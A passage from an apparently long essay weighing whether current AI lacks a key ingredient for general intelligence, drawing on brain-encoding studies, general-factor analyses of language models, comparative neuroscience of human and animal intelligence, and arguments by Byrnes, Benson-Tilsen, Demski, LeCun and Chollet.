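Brains make a better comparison because they weren't trained on a copy of the internet. In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) tested 43 language models on three sets of brain recordings from people reading or listening. They gave each model the same sentences, fitted a formula to predict brain activity from the model's representations, and used it to predict the activity for other sentences. They divided the correlation between predicted and recorded activity by an estimate of the highest correlation any model could reach given the noise.

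The best model, GPT2-XL, reached nearly 100% of the ceiling on two datasets and 32% on the third, but the ceilings on the first two were low (correlations of 0.32 and 0.17). Models that predicted the next word better also tended to fit the brain better (a correlation of 0.44), and Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that prediction shapes how the brain understands language. But untrained models also did far better than chance.

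In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) explain much of this without assuming any shared computation. The original study chose its test sentences at random, so sentences from one passage could end up in both the fitting data and the test. Brain activity changes slowly, so responses to neighboring sentences are similar whatever the sentences mean. Features that encoded only which sentences were close together in a passage predicted the main dataset better than GPT2-XL did. When Feghhi and colleagues kept whole passages out of the fitting data, sentence length and position accounted for all of the untrained model's success. Adding a list of numbers for each word, the same in every context, accounted for most of the trained model's success.

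Later work has found a real but limited resemblance between brains and language models. The 2025 review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* argues that if brains and networks share a representation, larger models should fit the brain better. But *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) found that models with 3 billion parameters fit as well as models with 7 to 14 billion. In *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026), only 67 of 432 results held up against matched controls, and the average gain per participant was indistinguishable from zero.

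*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes the experiment that provides the best evidence on the other side. Researchers used a GPT-based model to find sentences that should excite or suppress the brain's language areas, and the sentences did so in new participants. That result is hard to dismiss as a statistical accident. But the responses depended mainly on how surprising and how well formed a sentence was, and a brain could respond to both without working like a transformer. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* offers another explanation for the match between models and brains, which is that training on prediction happens to produce features useful for many tasks, and brains need such features whether or not they predict words.

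### One number for ability

Systems could also converge in what they can do. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. Factor analysis describes this pattern by splitting each score in two:

score on test i = λ_i × g + a part specific to test i

Here g is the general factor, a single number for each person or model, and λ_i, the loading, is how strongly test i depends on it. With standardised scores, g accounts for a share λ_i² of the variance on test i. Two tests with loadings of 0.8 correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

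AI models show this pattern strongly. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found that one factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation across 12 tests, with a weaker second factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reported 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks (standard tests). The research institute Epoch AI relies on this pattern to combine many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index.

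Burnell and colleagues, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), needed three factors, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. But they studied only 29 models, and the factors were correlated. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports correlations of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning and 0.43 between comprehension and language modelling.

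The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that a general factor doesn't require a general mechanism. Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated skills, each model is good at a random selection of them, and each test draws on a random 750. Any two tests then share about three-quarters of their skills, so their scores correlate at about 0.75. Factor analysis would find one factor accounting for 75% of the variation, even though no general ability exists. Such a large overlap is plausible for language models, because most of their benchmarks require reading a question, recalling facts and following instructions.

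Countries that win many Olympic medals in swimming also tend to win many in athletics, because wealth and a large population help in every sport, even though swimmers and sprinters don't share a technique. Likewise, a larger network with more training data improves at most things at once. In Burnell and colleagues' data, comprehension correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. This broad improvement counts against the idea that each subject needs its own engineering programme, but it doesn't show whether training produces one general method or thousands of special ones.

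The factor also describes only differences between models. If every model lacked the same ingredient, they might all score zero on some ability. Those scores wouldn't vary, so factor analysis could not detect the gap.

### Errors left over from training

Some weaknesses do appear in every model a study tests. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues compare such weaknesses to back pain and the love of fatty food, which people have because humans evolved under different conditions. They expected language models, which learn to predict internet text, to favour answers that are probable as text, even in tasks with exactly one correct answer. They found, for example, that models were better at reversing a list of words when the result read like ordinary writing.

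Bayes' rule would produce this error in a system that is unsure of its own working. Suppose a model decodes a message, and its working favours a rare word over a common one by 5 to 1. If the common word is 20 times as frequent in ordinary text, the posterior favours the common word by 4 to 1. The common word is a sensible guess for internet text but the wrong answer to the puzzle. A person who decodes the message letter by letter would have no reason to consult word frequencies. Language models' uneven abilities are therefore compatible with approximate inference, but they show how differently systems with different priors can behave.

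OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, had extra training in step-by-step reasoning. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) tested it on simple ciphers, Pig Latin, swapping articles and reversing lists. On all four tasks, o1 was more accurate when the correct answer was likely text, as were the five other models in the comparison. Reasoning training had not removed this bias, but o1 was an early reasoning model, and much stronger ones have followed.

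### A shared world or a shared method?

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for convergence. They imagine a network that learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. In the best such network, the similarity between observations a and b is

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + a constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If dogs appear in 10% of scenes, leads in 5% and both in 2.5%, the ratio is 0.025 / 0.005 = 5, so the network represents dogs and leads as similar. These frequencies are facts about the scenes. A network that sees photographs and one that reads descriptions would therefore learn the same similarities, provided that every event has exactly one photograph and one description.

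Real captions don't meet that condition, but results for colour come close to the prediction. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur together in photographs, and colour words by how language models represent them. Both arrangements resembled the layout of human colour perception.

The argument applies however the network finds the best representation. A surveyor with a measuring chain and another with satellite images will draw similar maps of the same coastline. Convergence is some evidence that systems solve the same problem, at Marr's computational level, but very little evidence that they follow the same steps. Vision and language models agree mainly on broad categories, so most of their resemblance could come from representing the same world, even if their methods had little in common.

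Shared data could explain much of the rest. Two language models have read many of the same pages, and people who could see wrote the text about colours. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often aim for human-like systems and build them on similar hardware. A cleaner test would use machines that learn from their own sensors, without human descriptions. Robots could provide one, but Huh and colleagues saw no comparable convergence in robotics in 2024. They attributed this partly to expensive, slow hardware, which limits the amount and variety of training data.

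## Is human intelligence an enlarged version of what other animals have?

General intelligence has arisen only once that we know of, when humans evolved from earlier apes. The human and chimpanzee lines separated roughly six or seven million years ago, which left little time for complicated new machinery to evolve. This suggests that the change was mainly in size. But one small change in design could also have spread in that time, so we can't tell from the dates alone whether human brains gained a new ingredient.

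### One learner with more neurons

In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Cannell argues against evolved modularity, which the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby popularised. They see the mind as a collection of specialised programs that natural selection built for jobs such as recognising faces, choosing mates and watching for predators. Cannell thinks brains learn nearly all such programs.

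Cannell thinks human brains have the same core design as those of other mammals, with more neurons and much more to learn from. One of his reasons is that genes can hold only so much information. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, or six billion bits. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, more than 16,000 for every bit, so the genes cannot specify each one and must encode patterns that repeat. The primary visual cortex has some 200 million neurons, but if it repeats one small circuit, specifying it can take as little information as specifying a much smaller area. Evolution could then enlarge a brain with very few new instructions, which Cannell thinks is what happened.

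However, six billion bits leave room for a lot of innate machinery. Spiders, for example, build webs without being taught. One of the essay's first readers objected that many newborn mammals already behave in complex ways, that each mental task has its usual place in the brain, and that damage to one place can leave a person unable to recognise faces. Cannell replied that damage to hardware also damages any software it has learned, so such injuries could occur whether the ability was innate or learned. Learned abilities could also settle in the same places, because fibres from the eyes reach the same part of the cortex in nearly everyone. As for newborns, he thinks an animal's reliance on learning depends on its lifespan and brain size.

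Humans have a long time to learn. Celeste Kidd and Steven Piantadosi have proposed that helpless infants needed more intelligent parents, and that helplessness and intelligence each drove the evolution of the other. Scientific American's *Does a Newborn's Helplessness Hold the Key to Human Smarts?* calls this idea hotly disputed.

### Does every part of the cortex do the same job?

The neurons of the neocortex, the outer sheet of the mammalian brain, form narrow vertical columns. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the neocortex performs the same basic operation everywhere, and that one area handles sight and another touch only because their inputs and outputs differ.

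Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT tested this on ferrets and published two results in 2000. In newborn ferrets, the researchers cut the fibres that carry signals from the ear to a relay on the way to the auditory cortex, and removed some of the usual targets of fibres from the eye. Fibres from the eye then grew into the vacant relay. The auditory cortex developed neurons that, like those in the visual cortex, responded to lines at particular angles, and neurons that responded to similar angles were grouped together.

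To find out whether the ferrets could see with this tissue, the researchers rewired only one side of the brain. They trained the animals through the normal side to go to one spout after a light and another after a sound. When they then showed a light that only the rewired side could detect, the ferrets went to the spout for light.

The rewired cortex did not work as well as a normal visual cortex. Its map of angles was less orderly, and the ferrets could not make out stripes as fine with it. Cannell suggests that crude surgery may explain these deficits, but they would also appear if the auditory cortex started out with a somewhat different layout. Sight and hearing are also fairly similar tasks, because both require finding patterns in signals from an orderly sheet of receptors. The result makes it likely that one learning method can serve several senses, but it is weak evidence about grammar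 or planning.

Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, and brain scans published in 2011 showed that they process the echoes largely with "visual" cortex. That year, Marina Bedny and colleagues also reported that part of the visual cortex responds to language in people born blind. There is no obvious reason why that area would have evolved to process language.

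Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean argued in *The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014) that the cortex may have no single universal circuit. They proposed that it has a set of elementary operations, which different areas combine in different ways, much as computer programs combine a chip's basic instructions. They noted that after nearly four decades neuroscientists still did not agree on what the universal circuit was, and that uniform neural networks had made little progress in language and reasoning. The second point was fair in 2014, but language models have since made it out of date.

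The anatomy still partly supports Marcus and his co-authors. The layer that receives most signals from the senses is thick in the visual cortex and barely visible in the motor cortex. The number of neurons under each square millimetre of cortex also varies between species. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) found 10,752 in an elephant, against about 80,000 in humans and 123,000 in squirrel monkeys. Cortex therefore did not expand just by adding copies of an identical column. But columns of different sizes could still follow the same learning rule, just as two different computers can run the same program.

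### Counting neurons

Elephants have much larger brains than humans, so brain mass cannot explain human intelligence. Suzana Herculano-Houzel proposed that the number of neurons matters more, particularly in the cortex. To count them, she dissolves brain tissue in detergent until only loose cell nuclei remain, then counts the nuclei in small samples of the liquid.

By this method, humans have about 86 billion neurons, 16 billion of them in the cortex. *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain* (Herculano-Houzel, 2012) argues that an enlarged monkey brain would have about these numbers. Primate brains pack neurons unusually tightly. Larger rodent brains have larger neurons, so a rodent brain with 100 billion neurons would weigh over 45 kilograms. Primate neurons stay about the same size in larger brains, so a primate brain with that many would weigh about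 1.45 kilograms.

The elephant was a good test of her hypothesis because its brain weighs three times as much as a human's. It also has three times as many neurons, 257 billion, but 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. Elephants may need so many there to control their trunks. The cortex has only 5.6 billion, about a third of the human number. These counts come from one animal, and they fit the hypothesis only if cortical neurons contribute much more to ability than cerebellar ones. Herculano-Houzel had earlier proposed the combined number in both structures as the best guide to ability.

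Whales are a harder case. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, examined ten pilot whales and estimated 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, almost twice the human number. They concluded that the number of neurons does not explain human abilities. They counted about 200 neurons per animal in thin samples under a microscope and scaled up to the whole neocortex.

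Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (*Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, 2025) think such estimates come from examining too little tissue. The microscope method had given 12.8 billion cortical neurons for the minke whale, but dissolving half of one whale's brain gave 3.2 billion for the whole cortex. For the pilot whale, Herculano-Houzel's group predicts about 3 billion, less than a tenth of Mortensen and colleagues' estimate. The two methods differ far less for humans. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion from three studies.

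The minke whale result makes the high pilot whale count doubtful, but it can't replace that count because it comes from a single animal of another species. Herculano-Houzel, whose hypothesis was at stake, also co-wrote the study. If the high count were right, whales may still lack human intelligence because they have no hands, or no culture that builds on itself, but that would mean neurons alone are not enough for human intelligence.

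Gorillas and orangutans have about half as many cortical neurons as humans, and a factor of two seems small next to the difference in what the species have achieved. Anyone who explains that difference by size must say why doubling the number of neurons would matter so much.

Even if they can, the argument from brains to machines has a gap. Evolution may have needed only more neurons to turn an ape into a human, but AI researchers did not start with an ape's brain, and all mammals might share an ingredient that present AI lacks. Cannell answers that trained networks develop features similar to those in the cortex. But different methods can produce similar representations, and his early critic pointed out that there was no clear evidence that brains learn by anything like backpropagation, the standard way to work out how to adjust a network's parameters.

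### How a little more memory could matter

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that humans inherited more information capacity than other primates, meaning that human minds can store more information, and pass more between their parts, in a given time. They explain how this difference in amount could look like a difference in kind, and argue that no separate adaptation for language, tools or social life is necessary.

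The argument is partly mathematical. A learner that can hold only three items in memory can't discover that ABAB repeats AB, because it never holds both copies at once. Cantlon and Piantadosi compared short sequences with the shortest programs that could generate them. For sequences of up to about four or five items, no program was shorter than the sequence itself, so even an ideal learner would memorise the items rather than learn a rule. With slightly more memory, rules become worth learning. Analogies such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" also require holding at least four items in memory.

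The exact threshold is uncertain because the shortest program depends on the programming language, as it does in Solomonoff's theory, and with four items the choice of language can decide the result. Results from memory tests are also mixed. After a year of practice, chimpanzees could remember the positions of five numerals flashed on a screen about as well as people could. With six numerals, chimpanzees scored 65% and people 80%. So chimpanzees can sometimes hold more than four items in memory, although they usually do much worse than people on memory tasks.

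Cantlon and Piantadosi's other evidence is that humans learn faster even when the task is neither social nor linguistic. In one test, the subject finds food under whichever of three wooden objects is the odd one out. Monkeys took 3,508 trials to reach 90% accuracy and chimpanzees 2,208, while children aged three to five took an average of 203 and six-year-olds 96. But finding the odd one out requires comparing the objects with one another, an ability some think other animals lack.

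### A new kind of thought

Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli defended that view in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008). They argued that other species can notice relations they perceive directly, such as that two shapes look alike, but that only humans represent a role separately from whatever fills it. For example, the dog and the cat swap roles between "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". Representing roles separately allows people to see that a dog is to a kennel as a bird is to a nest, even though the two animals look nothing alike and neither do their homes.

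They also thought animals often pass tests of "same" and "different" in a simpler way. Pigeons and baboons can learn to tell sixteen matching pictures from sixteen different ones but do much worse with only a few pictures, which suggests that they respond to the amount of variety. Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that crows and monkeys have passed simple tests of relations between relations, and that chimpanzees do better after learning tokens for "same" and "different". But the tokens may change the task, since a chimpanzee could match the tokens and ignore the relations they stand for.

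Marc Hauser, Noam Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch proposed in 2002 that the part of language unique to humans may be recursion, which means applying an operation to its own output. For example, a speaker can put "it is raining" inside "Mary thinks that it is raining", and then put that sentence inside a longer one. Cantlon and Piantadosi object that people get lost after about two levels of some kinds of embedding. They also cite an experiment in which people and macaques learned sequences of symbols. People spontaneously extended the sequences to new cases in a nested way, while the macaques did so only after extra training. This suggests that other primates can learn nesting, although animals can often pass such tests with simpler strategies.

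*Symbols and Mental Programs* (Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, 2022) makes the broader proposal that humans store patterns as short programs in an internal language. A square, for example, becomes "draw a side and turn 90 degrees, four times". In an earlier experiment by the same group, people and baboons had to pick the odd one out from six four-sided figures. People found this easier when the other five were regular, such as squares, but baboons did not. An image-recognition network predicted the baboons' errors better than the people's.

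Cantlon and Piantadosi point out that these theories cannot all be right about which single change was decisive, but the theories overlap more than this objection suggests. Roles, recursion and mental programs all require combining symbols into structures, so a single ability to do that might explain all three.

Evidence from the brain does not settle whether such an ability is new. *The prefrontal cortex*, a review of research on monkeys and humans, finds a continuum of functions in this front part of the brain. But it also reports that the area at the very front has grown enormously in humans, apparently along with more abstract thinking.

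### A bonobo and a child

In one experiment, researchers gave a bonobo and a two-year-old child similar training in spoken English and in a keyboard of symbols. Over nine months of tests, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words) to 3.19, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15.

The bonobo understood far more than he produced. He could follow unfamiliar requests such as "Put the ball on the pine needles" and tell "Put some water in the coke" from "Put some coke in the water". But he had trouble with "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly".

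Many attribute this gap to an inherited ability for grammar. Cantlon and Piantadosi think that long utterances and joined phrases overloaded the bonobo's memory. The linguist Robert Truswell argued in 2017 that the errors were too specific for memory overload to explain. The bonobo did about as well as the child on the requests overall but far worse on joined phrases, as one would expect if he understood word order but did not group words into phrases.

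To test whether memory is the limit, researchers could compare requests of the same length that differ only in whether they need such grouping. If it is, both kinds should be about equally hard. One bonobo and one child are too few to settle the question.

### What people learn from one another

A third explanation is that the main change was in what people learned. In *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023), Joseph Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna argue that human brilliance comes from communities that share information across generations rather than from innate brainpower. Henrich illustrates this with explorers who died in places where local people lived comfortably. In 1861, Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies in the Australian interior and ate a fern called nardoo without preparing it as Aboriginal people did to make it safe. Their brains were as good as anyone's, but they lacked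 knowledge that no individual could have worked out in time.

According to Discover's *The Long Journey to Complex Thought*, Michael Tomasello thinks this sharing began when our ancestors started to look for food together and needed gestures such as pointing to direct one another's attention. In his account, cooperation later spread to larger groups.

In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Tomasello and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on tests of space, quantity and cause. On social tests, such as copying a solution or following a hint, the children got about 74% right, roughly twice the apes' score. A general advantage in capacity should have shown up in both kinds of test. Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that social learning takes more capacity because the learner cannot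 control the pace of a demonstration. That is plausible, but the apes may also have been at a disadvantage because the demonstrators were human.

Culture does explain how people changed so much while their brains stayed nearly the same. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* compares marks made by Ice Age hunter-gatherers in central Europe with early writing from Mesopotamia. By its measure, the marks could have carried about as much information as the earliest forerunners of cuneiform, which appeared about 35,000 years later. The measure gives only an upper limit on that information, and nobody knows what the marks meant. If people had the capacity for writing so early, the long delay before it appeared probably had cultural causes.

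But culture can't be the whole explanation, because the bonobo had human teachers too and his utterances did not get longer. Human children must inherit something that lets them take in much more, which could be greater capacity, an interest in other people or a new way of combining symbols.

### Machines that learn from human text

If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, a general learner with enough capacity should acquire analogy, grammar and an understanding of other minds without being specially designed for each. A machine that can hold more information at once than a person should also find patterns that no person can. Cantlon and Piantadosi point out that some networks succeed at certain tasks only with billions of parameters, though they acknowledge that capacity's role in this is disputed.

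If humans have a new kind of thought, a network without it should handle familiar relations but fail when new things fill the same roles. The small transformers failed in this way when they had to add using symbols whose meanings kept changing. But language models write sentences with clauses inside clauses, even though nobody built a rule for recursion into them. In 2024, Declan Campbell and colleagues found that large pretrained networks were more human-like on tests of geometry, including sensitivity to regular shapes. These networks had learned from material that people made, so they may have picked up the products of symbolic thought without evolving the ability themselves. For AI, it matters only whether they can use what they picked up on problems unlike any in their training data.

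If the cultural explanation is right, machines trained on text start with much of what humanity took thousands of generations to learn. They should improve quickly until they have absorbed most of it, and then more slowly unless they can add to it. Human communities add to it by trying things out, keeping what works and teaching it to others. Machines should also be weaker at skills that people pass on by demonstration and rarely write down. This explanation leaves open whether machines need a new ingredient to make discoveries, or only the time and means to experiment.

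## What do those who think an ingredient is missing say it is?

### An undiscovered method of learning

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, thinks machines need a new ingredient to make discoveries as people do. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that language models don't have it.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Like Cannell, he regards the cortex as more or less one learning algorithm, and he notes that the brain's design fits into the genome and changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people invented farming, computers and rockets with that same design, unmodified. There are dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers of the cortex do, and simulations based on them are still rudimentary. He concludes that a far more capable learning method exists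 and that nobody has found it.

To get AI to do some kind of industrial design, somebody has to develop a system for it, and many researchers expect that AI will eventually do this development itself. Byrnes thinks the right method would make that development unnecessary. Eight billion people share basically one brain design, and any of them who wants to do industrial design can learn it. His other example is Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created with a grammar that no adult had taught them. A language model trained on text without any grammar would not start producing grammatical sentences.

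Such a method could still be undiscovered, despite the money at stake. Byrnes concedes that very profitable inventions rarely turn up long after they first became possible, but it does happen, as with wheels on suitcases. Some ideas that look simple in hindsight also took decades to find, such as Judea Pearl's theory of cause and effect.

The next step in the argument is weak, because a better method can exist without the present one failing. Birds showed that flight was possible, but aeroplanes fly without flapping. Byrnes believes that language models will never reach superhuman general intelligence, whatever anyone adds to them, but he says he won't argue for this in the essay. He guesses that the undiscovered method would need a thousandth of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Even that large a reduction would make the method a missing ingredient only if no affordable amount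 of compute could produce superhuman general intelligence without it.

A learning method simple enough to fit into the genome could still be much more complicated than anything now in use. The genome's six billion bits come to 750 megabytes, far more than the code needed to train a language model. One reader made a similar point in a long reply to the essay. He wrote that the brain looks more complex than a language model, and that although a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, finding them took years of research.

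Byrnes predicts that no group of language models will ever write a business plan, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help, as groups of people can. This is so hard that a few more years of failure would be only weak evidence for his view, but even a small firm that language models ran profitably for several years without human help would be evidence against it.

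### Copied ideas and original ones

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks that general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas and that there is little evidence researchers have most of them. He debated this with Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025). His main distinction is between originating an idea and copying one. A child largely works out for herself what a chair is, then attaches the word "chair" to the concept. He counts her concept as original even though other people already have it. A language model gets its concept of a chair from what people have written.

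He thinks models can't learn this ability from text because people hardly ever write it down. A published proof leaves out the false starts and the many small judgements about what to try next, and most mathematicians couldn't describe these if they wanted to. In the earlier *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he adds that how we usually judge people misleads us about machines. Someone who talks fluently about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, can almost certainly recognise its structures in a new setting, but the same fluency in a language model doesn't show that the model can. So when a machine does something impressive, he thinks we should also conclude that the task required less general intelligence than we thought.

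Demski agreed with much of this. Language models had explained textbook category theory to him flawlessly, then made basic mistakes as soon as he asked for a slightly new application. He had not yet tried this with models trained to reason step by step. But he thinks the models are "a little bit creative" and will become more so. He cited an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, who trained a language model on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function. The model could sometimes write out the function's code, which had not appeared in the training data. Benson-Tilsen replied that the model had only attached a new label to a concept it already had. That seems fair if the function is something like "add five", but less fair if the function is unlike any in the training data.

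Demski's better answer is that training has changed. A model that only imitates people can't get far beyond them. Human feedback raises the limit to what people can recognise as good, which is more than they can produce. Where a program can check the answers, as in much of mathematics and coding, the model can try many lines of reasoning and training can strengthen those that worked, so the limit becomes whatever somebody can test. This kind of training also weakens the argument about unwritten false starts, because the model makes false starts of its own. Benson-Tilsen objects that such tasks are short and easy to score, while a new concept may take years to form and nobody can grade it halfway.

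They also disagreed about what fixing a long list of shortcomings would show. Someone at an earlier live debate had compared AI research to whack-a-mole, because every time researchers fix one shortcoming, another appears that nobody had thought of. Demski answered that this is no great obstacle, because researchers can try again when a fix fails. Benson-Tilsen thought they might keep fixing shortcomings without ever producing a creative system. He compared them to people who see carriages go from one horse to two, four and eight, and predict a carriage that can pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become that strong, but not by adding horses. By the end, Demski had lowered his probability of an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) before 2030 from about 50% to about 30%.

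Demski also suspected that critics would keep redefining creativity as whatever machines can't yet do. Benson-Tilsen had less room to do this than most critics, because he had predicted that in the next few years language models probably wouldn't produce many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians, do insightful science on their own, or train on 300 times less data and still match the models of the day. A series of machine-made concepts that mathematicians used in their own work would refute the first prediction, but a proof of an old conjecture by known methods would not. Judges could rate such concepts without knowing which came from a machine, which would address Demski's worry about hindsight.

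### World models and planning

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the missing ingredient is a "world model", a system that predicts how its surroundings will change, including as a result of its own actions. He left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs, because he considers language models a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). In Paris on 16 September 2026, he repeated that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026). He has also described them as systems with a gigantic memory that retrieve answers but don't invent solutions (Xataka, *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*).

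He argues that text leaves out most of what people need to know to act in the physical world. Video contains this knowledge, but the obvious way to learn from video, predicting every pixel of the next frame, works badly. When wind blows through a tree, nobody can predict where each leaf will be, and people rarely need to know.

His alternative is the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. One network turns the visible part of a scene into a representation. A second network predicts the representation of the part that is hidden or still to come. Training compares this prediction with the representation of what was there. Because the comparison doesn't involve pixels, the networks can leave out a tree's leaves and keep the position of its trunk. They could also make every prediction correct by representing all scenes identically, but the representations would then be useless, so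 designers have to add something that prevents this. To plan, the system predicts the results of different actions and picks the actions that should bring it closest to its goal.

Meta tested this in 2025 with a model called V-JEPA 2, which trained on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. Given a picture of the desired result, it could make a robot arm pick up and move unfamiliar objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. This is good evidence that the method works for short tasks. LeCun acknowledges that longer tasks need planning at several levels. Someone travelling from New York to Paris thinks first about the flight, then about the taxi, and only at the last moment about getting up from the chair. Researchers don't yet know how a network could learn such levels for itself.

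LeCun could be right about nearly all of this even if no ingredient is missing. JEPA is a neural network that learns by predicting, and its designs are public. If it succeeds, scaling up language models won't have been enough, but the necessary principle was already known. The only remaining candidate for a missing ingredient would be the learning of levels, and it would count only if ordinary engineering couldn't supply it.

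LeCun has also underestimated language models before. In 2022 he said that no model trained on text, however large, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but chatbots soon got this right. A physical task would be a better test of his present view. If a system trained mainly on text could cook and clean in homes it had never seen, he would be wrong about what text leaves out.

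LeCun and Byrnes both expect another method to overtake language models. Byrnes fears that such a method could lead to human extinction, but LeCun has "zero concerns" about that, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

### Skill on unfamiliar problems

François Chollet, a software engineer who created a widely used programming library for neural networks, argued in 2019 that intelligence is the efficiency with which a learner acquires skills, after allowing for what it knew at the start. He argued that AI researchers were wrong to measure skill itself, because a designer can produce skill at almost any task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice. For example, DeepMind's AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself, while a person who played twenty games a day for forty years would play fewer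 than 300,000. If both reach the same standard, the person has learned far more efficiently.

He designed a set of puzzles called ARC to measure it. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. For example, the rule might be to find the largest shape and reflect it. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the rules use only ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry.

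Chollet thinks neural networks lack a way to put together a new program on the spot. They are good at recognizing that a situation resembles earlier ones, but an unfamiliar puzzle requires a new combination of steps. A plain search for the right combination would take too long, because ten steps with 50 possible operations each allow about 10^17 programs. If a network could narrow each step down to three likely operations, only about 59,000 would be left. So he proposes using a network's pattern recognition to guide a search through programs.

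Something like this may already have happened. When OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, did well on ARC in December 2024, Chollet suggested that it was searching through lines of reasoning that worked like programs written in words. AI systems have since solved nearly all the original puzzles. Training these models on problems with checkable answers was apparently enough, without a separate component to search for programs.

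A system can also score highly on one set of puzzles by practising on thousands of similar ones, which would again be skill gained from experience. To avoid this problem, Chollet has proposed that general AI will have arrived when nobody can think of new tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for machines. His case for a missing ingredient would therefore weaken each time designers tried and failed to invent such tasks.

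### How much data does a child need?

Children hear about two to seven million words a year, so a twelve-year-old has heard at most about 84 million. LeCun estimates that a typical large language model is trained on 20 trillion tokens, which is about 15 trillion words. That is about 180,000 times as many words as the child has heard. Many people take this as the clearest sign that brains use a better method.

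But LeCun himself compares bytes. At three bytes per token, the model's text comes to 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about two megabytes a second through the eyes, or roughly 100 terabytes in total, according to Kiến Thức's *bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*. LeCun concludes that the child has received more data than the model, and that machines need the same kind of data. However, children born blind receive almost none of this visual data and still learn to talk and reason. Raw bytes also overstate what the eyes deliver, because one moment usually looks much like the next.

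A common reply is that a child doesn't start from nothing. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain encode "a billion years of experience". If evolution did most of the training, it is unfair to compare a baby with an untrained network.

This is partly right. The genome is far too small to hold anything like a training set, but evolution could have passed down good learning rules and a rough idea of what to expect. That gives little support to the view that no ingredient is missing, because Byrnes thinks the missing ingredient is a set of evolved learning rules better than any researchers have. Evolution also gave nobody any experience of calculus or programming, which students learn from a few books. Here it is fairer to compare the student with a model that has already had its general training.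 Such a model can also learn a new task from a handful of examples, at least if the task isn't too unlike its training data.

Demski changed his mind about data efficiency because of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on no more text than a child might encounter. GPT-2 was trained on about seven billion words, while the competition allows at most 100 million. By Demski's account, entrants roughly matched GPT-2 by adjusting the model design and training on the same text many times. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed because GPT-2 is far below later models. Demski replied that he would once have expected even this to be impossible, and that the entrants had tiny budgets. He thinks a company that made a serious effort might reach GPT-4's level.

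If Demski is right, data efficiency is low because companies have found it cheaper to collect more text than to make models learn from less. That cost advantage will shrink once the text runs out. Xataka cites Epoch AI's estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of good public text, which companies could use up between 2026 and 2032. For many subjects, there was never much text to collect.

Testing Benson-Tilsen's prediction about data could settle this part of the argument. He later explained that he had in mind a model trained on ten times as many books as a well-read person has read by age 40. Someone who reads a book a week for thirty years reads about 1,500 books, so the model would train on about 15,000. That is a little over a billion words, around one ten-thousandth of what large models now use. If a model trained on that much text matched the leading ones, that would show that efficient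 learning doesn't need an undiscovered principle.

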